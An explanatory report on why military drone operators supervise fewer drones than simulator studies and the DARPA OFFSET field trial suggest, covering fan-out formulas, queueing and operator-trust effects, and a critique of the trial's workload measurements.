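# Why military operators control fewer drones than experiments predict

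## What is being compared: fan-out, span of control and crew size

A military drone flies with nobody on board, but it still needs a pilot or supervisor, someone to watch the camera picture, someone with the authority to approve a strike, and others to launch, land and repair it. Armed forces have wanted for at least twenty years to have one person run several drones instead. In 2005 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot might control several aircraft at once.

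Researchers had already begun to try this in simulators. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the studies available by then, taking from each the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively. These maximums ranged from 1 to 12. In a November 2021 field trial run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a single commander completed missions with about 100 ground and air robots, according to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023).

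Armed forces in the field are far below these numbers. In *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Richard Drake reports that most of the cheap drones in Ukraine have one operator each. He adds that even this is the exception among uncrewed systems, which typically take several people each to run. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, gives a similar baseline of at least one operator per aircraft for military drones. For robots in general, *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) puts the state of practice at one robot per human or fewer.

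None of these three statements is based on a census. *GURU* relies on a 2019 DARPA publication, and Perkins and colleagues cite a 2005 paper about search-and-rescue robots. Drake gives no source and is arguing that NATO countries should buy software for controlling many drones at once. Still, the three agree, though they come from different parts of the field. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported an exception: the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns one operator to a raid by five bomber drones. So "about one human per robot" fairly describes normal practice, though some units already manage more robots per person.

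### Three ratios from one unit

Part of the gap between 100 robots per person and several people per drone exists because the two ratios count different things. People use the term "human-to-drone ratio" for at least five quantities.

The experimental results are values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once while each still performs acceptably. Researchers either measure it or predict it with a formula. Fan-out is a capacity, so a person with a fan-out of six may still spend a whole career flying one aircraft at a time.

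The span of control is the number of drones one operator on duty actually controls at the same moment on an ordinary day. The mission crew is everyone working on a flight at a given moment, including sensor operators, planners, launch crew and technicians along with the operator. The unit headcount is everyone a unit needs to keep its drones flying over weeks, so it also includes the other shifts, the maintainers and the people on leave.

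A hypothetical unit shows how much these measures can differ. It keeps four drones in the air around the clock. On each shift, two operators control two drones each, while six other people plan missions, launch and repair the drones, and interpret images. Three such shifts cover the day, assuming for simplicity that nobody is ill, in training or on leave. The last column shows the same unit after better software lets one operator control all four drones.

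| Quantity | Two operators per shift | One operator per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Span of control | 2 drones per operator | 4 drones per operator |
| Mission crew | 8 people, or 2 per drone | 7 people, or 1.75 per drone |
| Unit headcount | 24 people, or 6 per drone | 21 people, or 5.25 per drone |

The original unit has two drones per person, two people per drone or six people per drone, depending on who is counted. The last column matters more for the argument. Doubling the span of control removes only an eighth of the people, because the other six on each shift have as much to do as before. An experiment could therefore be right about how many drones an operator can handle, even if applying its result would barely change the number of people the unit needs.

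Real units show the same spread. The main armed drone of the US Air Force is the MQ-9 Reaper. *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes its aircrew as a pilot, who flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and other sensors. One crew overseas handles take-off and landing, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission over electronic links. Air Force Reserve Command describes a third person in the control station, the mission intelligence coordinator. The pilot's span of control is therefore one drone, but the mission crew is at least three people, not counting the launch crew.

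The 2021 trial's figure of 100 drones per person counts only the commander. Adams and colleagues report that other team members stood in the field as safety spotters and changed batteries. Comparing the figure of 100 with "several people per drone" therefore compares a fan-out with a mission crew, and some of the apparent gap would disappear if both figures counted the same people.

The number of people per drone also depends on whether you count all the drones or only those on station. Drake writes that older types of drone can need up to 150 to 200 people each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a figure of about 170, but for a whole combat air patrol of Predators or Reapers. Such a patrol has four aircraft, which between them keep at least one over the target, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a brief from the Washington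 think tank CSIS. That makes roughly 170 people per drone on station, or about 43 for each of the four aircraft. Drake's figure is plausible only as a count per drone on station.

The fifth quantity is the Air Force's "crew ratio", the number of crews per combat line. It measures staffing, not span of control. A combat line, formerly called a combat air patrol, consists of the aircraft and people that keep one aircraft over an area around the clock. In November 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews per line, according to the follow-up notes to *Air Force*, GAO's 2014 report on drone pilots. With two people per crew, that is at least twenty pilots and sensor operators per line.

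The crew ratio also runs in the opposite direction to span of control, rising with the number of people per drone rather than falling. The Air Force warns in its guidance that low crew ratios reduce combat capability and harm flight safety. An "improved" crew ratio therefore means more people for the same coverage.

### Flying a drone and supervising one

Whether an operator can control more than one drone depends first on the type of control. In direct piloting the operator steers continuously, whereas in supervisory control the operator sets goals and steps in when needed while software does the flying. Drake's examples of supervisory control include orders to search an area, investigate a track or act as a decoy. Software handles the routes and keeps the drones apart, and the operator authorises attacks and assigns new tasks as the situation changes.

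Cummings and colleagues divide the work into three nested loops:

- The innermost loop is motion control, which keeps the aircraft stable in the air.
- Around it sits navigation: following a route, arriving on time, and avoiding threats and no-fly zones.
- The outermost loop is mission and payload management, where someone watches the sensors, works out what they show and decides what to do about it.

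A person or an automated system must also check periodically that the aircraft's systems are healthy. The inner loops take priority because if one fails, the outer loops fail too. For example, an operator who concentrates on the camera picture while the aircraft loses stable flight will soon lose the picture as well. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, an earlier US drone, to operators who got these priorities wrong. Hand-flying takes so much attention that little remains for the other two loops, let alone for a second aircraft.

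Software ran the innermost control loop in every study compared, but the studies differed in how much it did in the outer loops. Operators managed four or five vehicles when software helped with navigation and proposed actions that a person had to approve, an arrangement called management by consent. Two studies of uncrewed weapons reached higher numbers, one with eight search munitions and one with twelve Tomahawk cruise missiles. In both, software did all the navigation, and the person dealt only with high-level goals. Such weapons fly fast and do not come back, which leaves a person little time to do anything else with them.

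"Controlling" twelve missiles is therefore a less involved task than controlling four drones. Cummings and colleagues doubted that the studies could be meaningfully compared because they differed in what counted as control and in how much was automated. The figures from 1 to 12 are better read as describing different jobs than as estimates of one human limit.

Supervisory control is also a matter of degree, and having some of it does not guarantee a particular ratio of drones to operators. By 2007 every drone in the US inventory operated with some level of supervisory control, yet the Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two. The level can differ even between related aircraft. CSIS notes that the US Army flies the Gray Eagle, its version of the Predator, by point and click, with automatic take-off and landing, whereas the Air Force used a stick and throttle.

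The balance can even shift within one flight. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system that carries cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator supervises the group during the approach, can switch between drones with one click, and flies a single drone by hand only in the final minutes. A ratio quoted for the whole mission does not show this change, and the number of drones one operator can handle with such a system probably depends on how far apart in time they arrive. The ministry reports that deliveries by one battalion using the system doubled within a month, but gives no group size.

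### What counts as a swarm

The word "swarm" causes similar trouble, because journalists and manufacturers use it for almost any large number of drones. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article by Artem Veselov on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reserves the word for a group whose members exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour together, with limited human control. A hundred drones launched together along preset routes are instead a large salvo. Drones that follow synchronised plans without communicating may look like a swarm from the ground, but they don't meet the definition because all their coordination happened beforehand.

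Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones are mostly salvos by this standard, since each drone generally follows its assigned route. Span of control has no useful meaning for a salvo, because nobody supervises the drones after launch. Dividing the number of drones by the number of people who launched them can give a very large figure, but the count should include only drones that a person can still redirect.

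In the Ukrainian cargo system, one operator has several drones. The ministry describes central route planning but doesn't mention the drones negotiating tasks among themselves. Many products sold as swarms work this way. The robots in the 2021 trial, which Adams and colleagues call a swarm, also depended heavily on a central program, the dispatcher, which could choose the vehicles for each of the commander's orders. But the vehicles planned their own paths and, in some tasks, worked out among themselves how to avoid collisions.

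As long as the drones are coordinated, where the coordination happens may make little difference to the operator's workload. The location matters when radio links fail, because a central program can redirect only the drones it can reach, while drones that coordinate among themselves might carry on as long as they can still communicate with each other.

### A test for explanations

Trials differ from war in many ways, and almost any of these differences can be made to sound like the reason operators control so few drones. An explanation should therefore meet three conditions before we accept it.

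Any explanation has to specify which ratio the proposed cause lowers. In the hypothetical unit, adding one technician to each shift raises the headcount from 24 to 27 but leaves every operator with two drones. A need for technicians could therefore explain the headcount but not the span of control. Conversely, showing that operators are overloaded does not explain why a unit needs hundreds of people.

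The cause must also be present in the field and absent from the experiment, or at least much weaker there. Short battery life, for example, cannot by itself explain why one commander in the 2021 trial ran about 100 robots while an operator in the field controls one drone. The aircraft in that trial flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. Short battery life is still a burden on small drones, and it may add people to a mission crew because someone has to change the batteries.

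Finally, the cause should be weaker where each operator controls more drones. If a factor limits most operators to a single drone, the pilot with five bombers and the operator with a group of cargo drones should face less of it or have found a way around it. This condition is the hardest to check because public accounts of these units are short, and a cargo flight differs from an armed patrol in several ways, so a single case will seldom isolate one cause. Still, a factor that affects these units just as strongly as others is unlikely to be the main cause.

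A cause that meets all three conditions is credible, but its effect may still be small. Several causes may act on the same ratio, and removing one may change little if another would limit the operator to almost the same number of drones.

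## How fan-out is predicted and why predictions run high

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the predictions were too optimistic. If a formula predicts six drones per operator and people can manage only three, some of the shortfall would exist even in peacetime. This explanation applies only to the span of control, meaning the number of drones one operator can manage.

### Deriving the formula

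The usual formula goes back to *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), in which Olsen and Goodrich sought to measure how efficiently a robot uses one person's attention. They started with neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard.

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes without help and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's time. A full cycle lasts 12 minutes, and the drone takes up 2 of them, or one sixth of the operator's attention. An operator who moves from drone to drone without a break can therefore look after six:

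fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

fan-out = 10 / 2 + 1 = 6

The "+ 1" counts the drone that has the operator's attention while the other five fly alone. That drone may or may not do useful work in the meantime. Olsen and Wood pointed out in *Fan-out* (2004) that a car keeps moving while its driver steers it, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. The formula never gives a fan-out below one. If someone has to steer a drone continuously, its neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one.

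This calculation assumes that the robots are identical and work on independent tasks, so a problem with one never affects another. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) states both assumptions explicitly. The calculation also implicitly assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and that no two drones need help at the same time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes the result as the limit for a theoretically perfect system.

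A high fan-out also doesn't guarantee that much gets done. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives until it meets an obstacle. Slowing the robot lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its fan-out rises while its progress falls. Some tasks also don't benefit from more robots. For example, if there are two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing.

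Researchers still use this approach. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, cites a variant from Olsen and Wood that divides a robot's active time by its interaction time.

### Waiting in a queue

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, uses trials with a single robot to estimate how busy one person would be when helping ten robots learn tasks such as handling a test tube or a brush. The person would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Extending the same arithmetic until the person is fully busy gives about 30 to 120 robots. But the paper warns that its averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and it proposes pausing any robot that needs help until the person is free. An aircraft over enemy air defences can't pause like this, though a robot holding a test tube probably can without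 much harm.

The six drones in the example would face the same problem. They fit together only if each one needs help exactly when the operator has finished with the last. If the flying and interaction times instead vary at random around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes, the standard queueing model for one repairer looking after several machines gives these results:

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Drones flying unaided, on average |
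|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |

With six drones, each one waits almost 3 minutes every time it needs help. Going from six to eight nearly doubles the wait and raises the average number of drones working at once by little more than 0.5.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding wait time to the denominator:

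fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the example becomes 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original prediction.

If all the waiting comes from queues, this correction lowers the prediction too much. The 3-minute wait is for a team of six drones, and a team of three would wait less than a minute. A drone in a queue also doesn't take the operator's time, because the operator is busy helping another drone. The equation balances at about four drones, where the average wait is 1.3 minutes and 10 / (2 + 1.3) + 1 is almost exactly 4. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction.

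The acceptable wait depends on the mission. Six survey drones that each wait 3 minutes still cover more ground than three that hardly wait. But an aircraft heading towards a missile battery may be lost if it waits 3 minutes to be rerouted.

Limiting the operator's busy time leads to a similar answer. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula ignores this limit and assumes the operator can be busy all the time. In the table, four drones keep the operator's busy time below 70%, and five push it slightly above. The limit and the wait-time correction partly describe the same congestion, so applying both would count some of it twice.

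### Problems that nobody notices

A drone may also wait because the operator doesn't know it needs help. The operator loses this time outright, so correcting for it is easier to justify than correcting for queues. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulated strike mission to find out how common this is. In it, one person supervised four identical aircraft attacking air defences.

The aircraft started with routes and targets and flew themselves. The participants changed the plans when threats or orders changed, made sure that weapons were armed and fired within set time windows, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Each participant used one of four versions of the planning display:

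- The manual version listed targets and times in a text table.
- The passive version showed the same information on a coloured timeline.
- The active version also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule.
- The "superactive" version armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Twelve people took part, three for each version. Most were officers or officer cadets, and none had operational experience with drones. After up to two hours of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

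Cummings and Mitchell recorded an average of 81.5 seconds of interaction, 35.0 seconds of queueing and 263.7 seconds in which an aircraft needed help and the participant did nothing. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area. Time lost to these unnoticed problems made up 63% of all delay, including interaction time, in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

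When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into their formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the display. The drop was smallest with the superactive version, where the software fired unless someone objected. More assistance didn't always help. People with the active version became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to avoid predicted busy periods and lost track of the aircraft.

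These percentages deserve some caution. Every participant had four aircraft in every session, so the 67% is the difference between the results of two formulas applied to the same timings, not an observed drop in anyone's capacity. The groups were also very small, with three participants each, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge.

The simulation ran several times faster than real time so that a strike lasting hours would fit into 30 minutes. This shortened the time between problems but not the time participants needed to think, so an operator might have more capacity on a real mission of this kind. However, hours of quiet flying cause boredom, which Cummings and Mitchell name as another reason operators miss things. The experiment is good evidence that unnoticed problems can matter more than queues, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

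### Comparing predictions with measured teams

Crandall and Cummings took a more direct approach and varied the number of robots. Twelve people, mostly students, sent simulated robots into an unfamiliar maze to collect objects. To pick up each object, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a sensor image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. Each person did this with two, four, six and eight robots.

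The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

They then tried to predict this range from the timings in each condition. The basic formula's predictions rose almost linearly with the number of robots. They fell within the observed range when the timings came from teams of six or eight, but were too low when the timings came from smaller teams. The version with wait time gave fairly consistent predictions across team sizes, but these were also too low. None of the four methods they tried predicted the observed range reliably.

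This result complicates the idea that predictions run high. It arose mostly because neglect time changed with team size. People with only two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect time. With eight robots, they left each one alone until it arrived. Robots in larger teams also travelled further because they went deeper into the maze. A neglect time measured with two robots therefore reflects how people operate robots when they have little else to do.

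Olsen and Wood had found an error in the opposite direction. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a goal and measured how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These neglect times were consistently longer than those in actual use. Videos of the sessions showed two reasons. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early, and they often didn't trust it to solve small problems, so they gave it short, safe goals. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much of a robot's running time overlapped with the user's attention to it.

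Whether the prediction is too high or too low depends on how the neglect time was obtained. If a manufacturer tests how long a drone can fly by itself and uses that figure in the formula, the prediction will be too high.

### What the robot can do and what the operator expects

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a new model. It splits neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the operator estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

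In the running example, an operator keeps fewer drones working by either underestimating or overestimating how long they can fly without help. An operator who expects 4 minutes when the drone could fly for 10 returns too early. Each cycle then takes 6 minutes instead of 12, which leaves time for only three drones. An operator who expects 15 minutes leaves each drone waiting for help for 5 minutes in every cycle. Of six drones, only about four would then be working at any moment, including the one the operator is helping.

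To test the model, researchers need to record what the operator expects, and most simulations don't do this. Perkins and colleagues therefore built a game modelled on an escape room. A player sends robots to fetch keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work by itself, and a timer counts down from that estimate. Players can't follow the robots continuously, which keeps watching separate from commanding. The program counts the active robots each second, and this count is the measured fan-out.

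In the 2025 study, the two most common older models both overestimated the measured fan-out, as the new model predicted they would. In a later experiment, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), the researchers made the robots' environment and behaviour less predictable, and the new model was again more accurate than two earlier ones. After they calibrated the models for measurement error, the new model still had an upper limit, which the older models lack.

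The experiments are still games with simple robots. In the first version, the robots moved in straight lines at a known speed, so a player could learn to estimate their running time quite well. Military operators have to judge drones whose endurance changes with weather, terrain and the enemy, so their estimates are likely to be worse than those measured in the experiments.

Better software may not let operators control more drones. Suppose an update lets each drone fly alone for 20 minutes instead of 10, which raises the potential fan-out from 6 to 11. If operators still check every drone after 10 minutes, out of habit or because they don't trust the update, each will still control only six. Perkins (2025) similarly concludes from three experiments, in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, that the number of robots per person depends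 on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' ability, and not on autonomy alone.

### Commanding groups

No plausible correction to these numbers would produce a fan-out of 100 robots. With 2-minute interactions, each robot would have to work alone for 198 minutes between interactions. Even if each aircraft in the 2021 trial had needed no help for a full 20-minute flight, an operator controlling 100 of them could have spent only about 12 seconds on each interaction.

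An operator can instead give one command to many robots. If a group of five needs no more attention than a single drone, the operator in the example can handle six groups, or 30 drones. Perkins extended the model to cover this case, which the older formulas can't represent because they are based on a person dealing with one robot at a time.

Perkins found that operators need to command robots in groups to control large teams, but that doing so measurably reduces how much they see of what each robot is doing and how well they can direct it. In the example, the group of five needs little attention only while all five drones behave as expected. If one has a damaged camera or starts drifting off course, the operator has to find out which one it is and then deal with it separately. The interaction time is then that of a single drone plus the time spent searching.

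This trade-off is probably more serious for armed drones than for most others, because an operator who has to approve a weapon release needs to know what one particular drone sees. Someone surveying a forest can accept not knowing where each drone is, as long as the group covers the area.

### When the number of drones changes

All of these formulas also assume that the number of drones stays the same, although drones get shot down, run out of power and return with fresh batteries. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments on how such changes affect the operator. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones crossing a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

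After a small increase in the number of drones, participants rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. Changes of eight drones or more largely removed this pattern and instead affected accuracy, which fell after increases and rose after decreases. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful.

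Losing a few drones in combat may not relieve the operator as much as the smaller number suggests, because the workload lingers after the number falls. But the effects were modest, and small changes in the number hardly affected accuracy. Software could also do most of the work of spotting a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test assigning tasks to drones or solving unexpected problems, which would take up more of an operator's time. The study gives a reason to leave some spare capacity when setting team sizes, but it doesn't explain why operators control one drone instead of several.

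### When the formula is too low

Some researchers argue that fan-out is too pessimistic. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), Mau and Dolan showed that the order in which an operator helps robots greatly affects their total downtime. Suppose two robots need help at the same moment, one for 10 minutes and the other for 5. If the operator starts with the longer job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, 25 in total. Starting with the shorter job reduces the total to 20.

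Mau and Dolan developed a scheduling rule from this idea that also accounts for when each call arrives. They simulated 25 robots with a neglect time of 180 time units and counted how many an operator could help within that period. The jobs came in three lengths, averaging 5, 25 and 45 units. Dividing neglect time by average interaction time gives 7.2 robots. In the simulation, the operator could help 6.60 robots in order of arrival and 11.06 under the new rule.

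The new rule's advantage depended on how much the jobs varied in length. When all jobs took about 15 units, the simple calculation predicted 12 robots and the new rule gave 11.55, so scheduling brought no gain over the prediction. When jobs took 5, 85 and 165 units, the operator helped 6.51 robots under the new rule but only 1.78 in order of arrival.

*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2007) calls fan-out a lower bound on the maximum team size in any practical situation, and *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) reaches the same conclusion. Cummings and Mitchell, however, regard the fan-out formula as an upper limit that real people won't reach.

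Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the operator. The 2006 simulation used a simulated operator who always followed a central list. The robots reported every problem to this list, and repair times were known in advance. This eliminated unnoticed problems, which caused the most delay in the strike simulation. All jobs also had equal priority. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that a rule favouring short jobs can leave a robot with a difficult problem waiting for a long time. An operator who helps 11 of 25 robots within a period therefore does not necessarily keep 11 robots above an acceptable standard.

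Still, their result weakens the case for large reductions. Software could flag some of the problems that participants overlooked in 2008, such as an aircraft circling for no reason, and put the alerts in a sensible order. An operator with a good alert list should do better than the wait-time formula predicts, if the drones can detect their own problems and the list doesn't distract the operator as the active display did.

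### How much of the gap this explains

In the running example, the corrections reduce the predicted fan-out from six to three or four. Applying the full range from the strike simulation would give between two and just under four. A fan-out of one would require a reduction of 83%, more than Cummings and Mitchell found with any version of their display.

Better formulas can explain why people in experiments manage fewer robots than predicted, but not why operators in the field control fewer drones than people in experiments. In the maze experiment, people who didn't work in robotics actually controlled four to six robots after a short training session. The Ukrainian operator with five bombers is within that range. Most military operators control far fewer, even though queues, missed problems and distrust affected the experiments too.

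These causes could still matter if they are much stronger in the field. Jamming can shorten the time a drone can safely fly alone, and a drone that has found a target may have to wait while someone else approves the strike. Under the formula, a drone that can fly alone for 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes of attention has a fan-out below two only if it waits more than 8 minutes every time it needs help. A cheap drone that someone steers by hand has a neglect time of a few seconds, so its predicted fan-out is already one without any extra cause.

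## What the hundred-robot field trial measured

The main evidence that one person can supervise about 100 robots comes from the last exercise of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA program started in 2017. The program aimed to give small infantry units up to 250 air and ground robots for operations in cities. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built complete systems and brought them to Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts their combined fleets at more than 300 robots. The workload study by Adams and colleagues covers the Raytheon team, which they were part of.

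### The mission and the commander's job

The exercise took place in a mock town of 43 buildings. DARPA had put up printed square codes, similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes. Each code stood for something a soldier might find, such as a clue, a civilian, a bomb or an armed enemy. The robots read the codes with their cameras and interacted with some of them by Bluetooth. An enemy code could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop until a simulated medic revived it. In a typical mission, the robots searched the buildings for clues, used the clues to find an important target, and then secured it.

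The Raytheon team planned to bring at least 250 robots but ended up with 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). Of these, 139 were small multi-rotor aircraft and 44 were ground vehicles. The most expensive model cost about $3,900.

The commander worked indoors and could hear the aircraft take off but not see them. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the virtual-reality display, which showed the town as a tabletop model that the commander could turn and enlarge. Pointing at a robot's symbol brought up its battery level, current task and whether its data was up to date. The display had no live video, which the team had found of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and robots often lost contact.

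Commanders gave most orders as "tactics", which worked like plays in American football. The tactic for inspecting a building, for example, needed four aircraft to look at the sides and a fifth for the roof. The commander could select a building and order an inspection without naming any aircraft. The dispatcher program then chose the nearest free ones with suitable cameras. An aircraft with a low battery could hand its task to a fresh one without involving the commander.

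The team also wrote mission plans in advance and tested them in a simulator. Each plan appeared above the model town as a tree of tasks with a button for each stage. Pressing one button could send out dozens of robots. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams told Robertson that launching a plan hardly changed the commander's workload. Preparing a new tactic during the mission raised the workload until the commander issued the order.

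Walker and colleagues argue that the fan-out formula does not apply when an operator treats the whole swarm as one unit. Such an operator may do better by leaving the swarm alone for a while, because a new order can interrupt robots that are still settling into the last one. The formula becomes relevant again later in a mission, when the commander has fewer working robots and deals with them individually. Walker and colleagues also observed that individual robot failures caused the operator considerable stress, although swarms are supposed to cope with losing members.

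The robots did solve many problems by themselves. In the first hour of the shift on 16 November, Brown and Adams recorded 241 occasions when an aircraft could not find a clear path. The blockage lasted less than 30 seconds in 195 of these cases, and very few lasted more than a minute. If each one had needed the commander's help, the commander would have had to step in about every 15 seconds.

### How many robots were active at once

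The shift on 16 November gives the clearest count, because the team was trying to launch as many robots as possible in front of visitors. The team set out 91 physical robots, 81 of them aircraft. In the first 35 minutes, a single commander launched 74 different ones, many more than once.

The robots may not all have been active at once. Enemy codes quickly neutralised many of them, and most of the aircraft had returned by minute 15. The team then revived them and changed their batteries, and the commander sent them out again. Adams and colleagues plot the number of active robots over time but do not state the peak, which can't have been above 74 in those 35 minutes and was probably lower. Near the end of this period the commander issued one tactic meant for close to 60 robots, so several dozen active at once is a reasonable estimate.

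The count for the whole shift reached 103 only after the team added 30 virtual robots, which the commander saw and commanded in the same way as the physical ones. The virtual robots are a fair test of whether the display and commands work with larger numbers. But they are easier to supervise, because they don't crash, block physical aircraft or need battery changes.

The largest deployment came two days later, with 140 physical and 50 virtual robots available. Two commanders each took half of the team's area, and together they launched 110 different robots. The team had planned to fly 118 physical robots under one commander on 17 November, but network failures and wind prevented this. None of the single-commander shifts for which Adams and colleagues give usable numbers had 100 physical robots in operation.

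Public accounts often give higher figures. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. Those numbers match none of the shifts that Adams and colleagues list. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a figure of up to 250 vehicles at once. At least 67 of those would have had to be virtual, since the team owned only 183 physical robots.

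The Northrop Grumman team reported that one user controlled a larger number of physical robots, 174 in all, of which 84 were aircraft and 90 were ground vehicles (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). Ground vehicles are less demanding in one respect, because they can stop and wait when something goes wrong. If all 174 were active at once, one person was controlling well over 100 physical robots. However, the workload results come from the Raytheon team's commanders, so they can't show how hard the Northrop user was working.

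### How the workload estimates were made

The commanders wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks estimated cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload from 30 seconds of readings at a time. Adams and colleagues added a value for visual workload and combined all five into an overall score from 0 to 100, updated every five seconds. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

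Adams and colleagues never measured visual workload, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset. They instead used an average from an existing model of one person supervising one large drone. They did the same for speech on the shifts without usable recordings. The noise meter also kept failing. Even on the five shifts when it worked part of the time, it supplied only 22% of the readings, and they filled the gaps with values drawn at random around the average.

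The visual substitute matters most because watching many moving symbols is a large part of this job, and one of the two commanders ranked visual work as the biggest contributor to overall workload. But the score uses the same visual value whether the commander is watching 5 robots or 70, so it can't show whether larger swarms overload the commander visually.

The algorithm can also overestimate physical workload, because stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm can count as physical effort. On 16 November it reported very high physical workload at moments when the commander was making little physical effort but felt under great pressure from the visitors, so some of the reported overload was probably stress.

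The main reported result is that commanders were overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. The actual count was 377, or 3.1%, and the published figure appears to be the ratio of overloaded to normal estimates. The large total also makes the sample look larger than it was, since all the estimates came from two people and successive ones used overlapping data.

The average also combines very different shifts. In the table, A and B are the two commanders, and the robot counts come mainly from the briefings before each shift. The published numbers for 14 November don't add up.

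| Shift | Commander | Physical robots | Virtual robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, four shifts in a hotel | A or B | 0 | 17 to 93 | 3.9% |
| 12 Nov | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov | A | unclear | unclear | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, midday | B | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, afternoon | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
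| 18 Nov, morning | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, afternoon | A and B (only A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

About 40% of the estimates come from shifts with no physical robots, with about 30, or with two commanders. Leaving these out raises the share of estimates in overload to only 3.8%, so they don't explain the low average. While the visitors watched the demonstration on 16 November, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) were in overload. After they left, the share fell to 4.7%.

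Commander B's share rose steadily with the number of physical robots, from 2.3% with 27 to 7.7% with 91, but disruptions seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of robots. The two highest values come from the day with visitors and the day with the worst technical problems. The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, while the team was trying to restart the system with 30 virtual robots.

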